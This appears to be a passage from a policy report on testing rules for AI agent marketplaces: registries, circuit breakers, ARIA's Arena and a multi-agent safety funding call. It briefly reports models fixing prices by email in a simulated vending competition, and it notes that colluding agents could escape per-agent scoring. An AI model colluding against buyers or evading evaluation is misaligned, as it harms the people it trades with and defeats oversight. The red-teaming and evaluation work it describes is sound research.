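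| Buy a system | A successful test on the buyer's own work, and a realistic total price | The price, plus any disruption to services | Moderately, if the buyer can take its records elsewhere |
| Endorse a voluntary standard | Independent versions that work together, and a security review by outsiders | Firms build their software around a poor design | With difficulty once many firms have adopted it |
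| Require it by law | A measured fall in real harm, resistance to attackers, known costs for small firms and an authority able to enforce it | Every firm pays, and buyers may trust a false assurance | Slowly, and leaked data stays leaked |
| Wait | Signs that harm is rare or small, and something specific to learn in the meantime | Harm during the delay, and standards that others set | Easily, but nobody can recover records that firms never kept |

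Endorsing a standard is harder to reverse than it looks, because insurers and large buyers may start to require it even if it began as voluntary. Waiting is also a decision that needs evidence, because a government that collects none while it waits will know no more in two years than it does now.

A simple rule explains most of the differences between the rows. Let p be the probability that a system works as hoped, B the net benefit if it does, and L the loss if it doesn't. Acting is better than doing nothing when

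p × B > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L / (B + L)

The figures in this example are invented. A trial of an agent registry on the lamp marketplace might lose $50,000 if the registry fails and gain $450,000 if it works, so the trial is worth running if the registry has more than a 10% chance of working. A national law might lose $30 million if it fails and gain $20 million if it works, so it would need more than a 60% chance of working. An expiry date could lower that threshold to 20% if it limited the loss to $5 million, though this assumes that lawmakers would notice the failure and let the law lapse.

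The rule also justifies acting on less evidence in an emergency. If an attack were spreading from one platform to another, the benefit of stopping it could be so large that a temporary order to halt agent trading would make sense even with hardly any evidence that halts work.

### A mandatory agent registry

The first proposal is a law similar to Hadfield's design. It would create a public registry of sales agents and require buyers to refuse any agent not listed in it.

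Prototypes offer little support for a law requiring AI agents to be registered. None of the four completed experiments on agents' rules tested a registry. Laws et al. measured how well a registry's computers handled extra defences, but not whether buyers lost less money. The strongest evidence comes from older registration systems for websites and internet routing, which show that registration can work when somebody has the power to exclude those who refuse to register.

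The marketplace's operator could learn a lot from existing complaints before anyone builds a registry. Suppose buyers reported 100 bad sales last year. In 70, an identifiable seller had made an honest mistake, such as supplying the wrong plug; in 20, an identifiable seller had lied; and in 10, the operator never found out who was behind the agent. The registry would do nothing about the 70 mistakes. It might help other marketplaces refuse the sellers who lied, if marketplaces shared the operator's findings. It would directly address the 10 sales by unidentified sellers, but those sellers have the most reason to stay unregistered or hide behind a shell company.

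A general legal requirement to register is therefore premature, because it would impose costs on every seller and no study has yet measured the benefit. The evidence supports a trial in which one marketplace makes registration a condition of membership. It could also support a voluntary standard once independent teams have built registries that recognise each other's entries.

A narrower legal duty is easier to defend. The law could require each marketplace to know which company is responsible for every agent it admits, and to release that information through legal process. Marketplaces already check the companies that hold accounts with them, so this duty depends much less on untested technology. It also leaves the data with separate operators instead of creating one central target.

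Supporters of a mandate can fairly object that a trial on one marketplace would not show what a law could do on the open internet, where no operator can exclude anyone. A legislature could test the law's effect there by first applying it to one high-risk group, such as agents that hold customers' money. The case for extending the mandate to other groups would become strong if untraceable sellers caused a large share of losses, banned sellers rarely returned, and small firms could register cheaply.

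### An automatic circuit breaker

The second proposal would suspend new agent orders on a marketplace whenever a measure of risk, such as the rate of disputed sales, passed a threshold. The operator already has this authority under its contracts and can change the threshold in an afternoon.

False alarms can make the breaker cost more than it saves. A year has 8,760 hours. If the breaker trips by mistake in 0.5% of them, the marketplace will halt unnecessarily about 44 times a year. At $3,000 in lost trade per halt, that costs about $132,000. If the breaker also stops two real emergencies that would each have cost $50,000, it saves $100,000, so the marketplace is worse off with it. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% reduces mistaken halts to about nine a year and their cost to about $26,000, which makes the breaker worthwhile.

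The operator can measure that rate without stopping any orders by running the breaker in the flag-only mode that Kaptein and colleagues recommend. A few months of records would show when the breaker would have tripped and what was happening at the time. Only a live trial could show whether a halt limits the damage or makes sellers rush to close deals before it, as investors may have done in China. The trial should let orders in progress finish and include attackers who try to trigger a halt, since a rival marketplace might gain from one.

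The evidence is good enough for an operator to start the flag-only stage now and move to a live trial if false alarms are rare. A government could reasonably require large marketplaces to have a way to stop agent trading and to rehearse using it. Writing a particular threshold into law would be a mistake, because tightening the threshold too far made safety worse in SWARM, and stock exchanges have had to revise theirs even with far better data. A breaker that halts several marketplaces at once should wait until their operators agree on what to measure and who would bear the cost of a mistaken halt.

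### Scaling Trust and its Arena

Two funding programmes aim to produce better evidence. The larger is Scaling Trust, a £49.8 million programme from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It pays for open-source tools that let agents deal securely with strangers, fundamental research, and an Arena where outsiders attack the results. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) sought a partner to build the Arena and set aside about £10 million for it over three years.

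The request describes two kinds of test. A benchmark measures one agent's ability at a specific task, and anyone can run it alone. A challenge brings several agents together and gives each a task and a security policy. In a lamp-market challenge, for example, a purchasing agent might have to buy 2,000 lamps without revealing that its budget is $60,000. It would receive one score for utility, based on whether it got the lamps, and another for security, based on whether it kept the budget secret. ARIA wants both scores because an agent could avoid leaking anything by never communicating, but it would then be useless. Secondary measures would cover the cost of completing a task and performance across different challenges.

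Red teams would enter only to make other agents break their security policies. ARIA would add its own baseline agent and baseline red team to give newcomers something to beat. It tentatively planned to offer £250,000 in prizes each quarter and £1 million each season.

The design has since become more physical. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page, the Arena will be a site in the UK where agents run organisations in a small economy, operate machines and sell real products and services. ARIA is building it with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design, and has published an initial specification. In March 2026, ARIA planned to launch the Arena in October, but it now expects to open it in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

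ARIA judges the whole programme by broader criteria, set out in its thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026). ARIA hopes for tools that work without regular human intervention and make possible some dealings that were previously impossible or too expensive. It also wants competition results and scientific guarantees that justify trusting the tools, and evidence that companies use them. None of these criteria has a numerical target, so it will be hard to say at the end that the programme fell short.

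For the policy decisions above, the Arena's great strength is its attackers, which none of the prototypes in the lamp-market comparison has faced at this scale. Its weakness is that it mainly scores agents, while a government wants to know about rules. Two sales agents that agreed on a high price could complete their tasks and keep their secrets, so their scores would not fall unless the organisers had written a policy against collusion. According to a profile by AI Engineer, Andon Labs' earlier competition between simulated vending businesses also scores each agent individually. Models in that competition fixed prices by email.

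A regulator could help fill this gap by proposing a challenge that runs the same market with and without a registry or a circuit breaker, since ARIA wants outsiders to be able to propose challenges. The comparison would need repeated runs to produce statistically significant results, and ARIA has said it may repeat challenges for that purpose.

The thesis also warns that teaching agents cryptography might help misaligned agents or criminals collude against people, and that early versions of the tools could leak information if many people adopted them.

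Money for the other two tracks is still available in principle. ARIA (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million in its first call, which closed in March, and has since selected projects. ARIA accepts applications to a later call continuously and reviews them each quarter. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice listed a cut-off of 31 October 2026, and ARIA's *Scaling Trust* funding page does not yet give dates for the next cycle.

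### The Schmidt Sciences call

*Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is a funding call for research on how to keep a world safe when it contains millions of interacting agents built and deployed by many parties. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, launched it in June 2026 with ARIA, Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation, and with support from Google's charitable arm. The fund is worth up to $10 million, enough for ten of the largest grants.

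The call treats the lack of realistic test environments as the first obstacle. It calls for environments where agents built on leading models use real tools, remember past dealings and interact over long periods. Researchers must also work out when people should and should not trust conclusions from a simulation. That requirement directly addresses the gap between an experiment and a real marketplace, and few existing prototypes meet it.

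The call excludes "toy systems", including simple games with no credible way to extend the results to realistic agents, so the two-firm Cournot market would probably not qualify as it stands. It also excludes solutions that need one party to control every agent. Proposals may not apply an existing identity or reputation scheme to agents without addressing how agents differ from people, such as being easy to copy.

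Both lamp-market proposals fall within the call's scope, which includes ways to update and revoke IDs when agents are copied, changed or merged. The call also lists circuit breakers and limits on agents' speed as possible ways to calm an unstable network. It gives preference to strengthening existing protocols, because replacing an entrenched one is less likely to succeed. But it excludes purely legal and policy research, so it won't settle who should run a registry or whether sellers would accept one.

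Applications to the *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* closed in early August. Decisions were due in autumn 2026, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's page on the fund, but the funders do not appear to have announced any awards by early December. Projects will last one or two years, so most are unlikely to produce final results before 2028.

### What a sound trial would look like

The lamp marketplace can test its registry sooner. It could begin with play money and then allow real orders of up to $500, with all payments in escrow. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes agent economies by their permeability, or how freely their effects pass into the human economy. A trial can increase permeability in steps. Play money limits the damage but also removes much of the reason to cheat, so only the later stage can show how real sellers behave.

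Before the trial starts, the operator should publish the main outcome it will measure and how it will analyse the data. A good choice is the share of orders on which the buyer loses money, rather than the number of registered agents, which can rise while buyers lose as much as before.

The comparison group takes some care. If the operator required half of the lamp sellers to register, the other half would still compete with them and might change their behaviour too. It would be better to assign whole product categories at random, so that lamps might require registration while curtains do not. The number of categories then limits what the trial can detect, however many orders each one contains. The smallest difference it has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

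2.8 × s × √(2/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the loss rate between categories and n is the number of categories in each group. If buyers normally lose money on 5% of orders, s is 2 percentage points and each group has 20 categories, the trial can reliably detect a fall of about 1.8 points, to 3.2%. Detecting a fall of one point would take 63 categories in each group. The operator should also check whether total losses fell, because dishonest sellers may just have moved from lamps to curtains.

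Outside attackers should receive the specification, plenty of time and a reward for each success. Their tasks could include returning after a ban, registering a shell company and getting an honest rival removed from the registry. The operator should exclude their orders from the main comparison, or the results will reflect how hard the attackers tried as well as the registry's effect. The ordinary participants should use agents from several vendors, with results reported separately for each vendor.

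The operator should also record in its results the delay per order, the legitimate orders it blocked, staff time, and what registration cost a seller with 100 orders a year compared with one that had 10,000. It should publish failures as well as successes. ARIA's thesis offers a workable model of openness by default after 60 days, with a longer embargo for unfixed vulnerabilities.

Finally, the trial needs a stopping rule. The operator might end it immediately if personal data leaks, or if the registry blocks more than 2% of legitimate orders in a week. Otherwise it should run for its planned length, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes a false positive more likely. If the operator tests the accumulating data ten times at the usual 5% threshold, a registry that has no effect has about a 19% chance of appearing to work at least once.

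### How prototypes can mislead policymakers

The organisations that know a system best often gain when a government adopts it. For example, Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that trade between agents needs open standards for proving human consent. FIDO develops such standards. He may well be right, and FIDO has relevant experience, but a government should not rely on FIDO alone to decide whether those standards are ready.

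Public and charitable funders also have interests. ARIA says the Arena can be a "neutral" testing ground that no single AI company could run. ARIA sells no agents, but it pays for some of the tools that will be tested there, plans to help the teams find customers and wants the UK to benefit commercially. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announces the Schmidt Sciences call, so a leading AI developer is helping to fund research into how agents fail together. The best safeguard is to let someone with no stake in the result choose the outcomes, analyse the data and publish without the sponsor's approval. ARIA's planned oversight board, with members from universities, industry and civil society, could do part of this job if its remit covered more than changes to challenge rules.

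Demonstrations can mislead even when every number in them is accurate. A vendor that tries 20 useless designs, each with a 5% chance of looking good by luck, has a 64% chance of finding at least one to show. Competitions have a similar problem, since the leading team's score usually reflects luck as well as skill. A government can protect itself by asking for the results of every run, including those of abandoned designs. It should then judge the system on new scenarios that it chooses after the vendor has handed over the final version.

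Sellers can also comply with a rule without making buyers any safer. Each lamp seller could register a company that has no assets and an address nobody visits, and inspectors who check only that an entry exists would report full compliance. The marketplace should instead buy lamps anonymously from registered sellers, count how many arrive with the wrong plugs, and try to serve legal papers at a sample of the registered addresses. If most of the papers come back undelivered, the registry has failed in its main purpose, which is to make sellers legally reachable.
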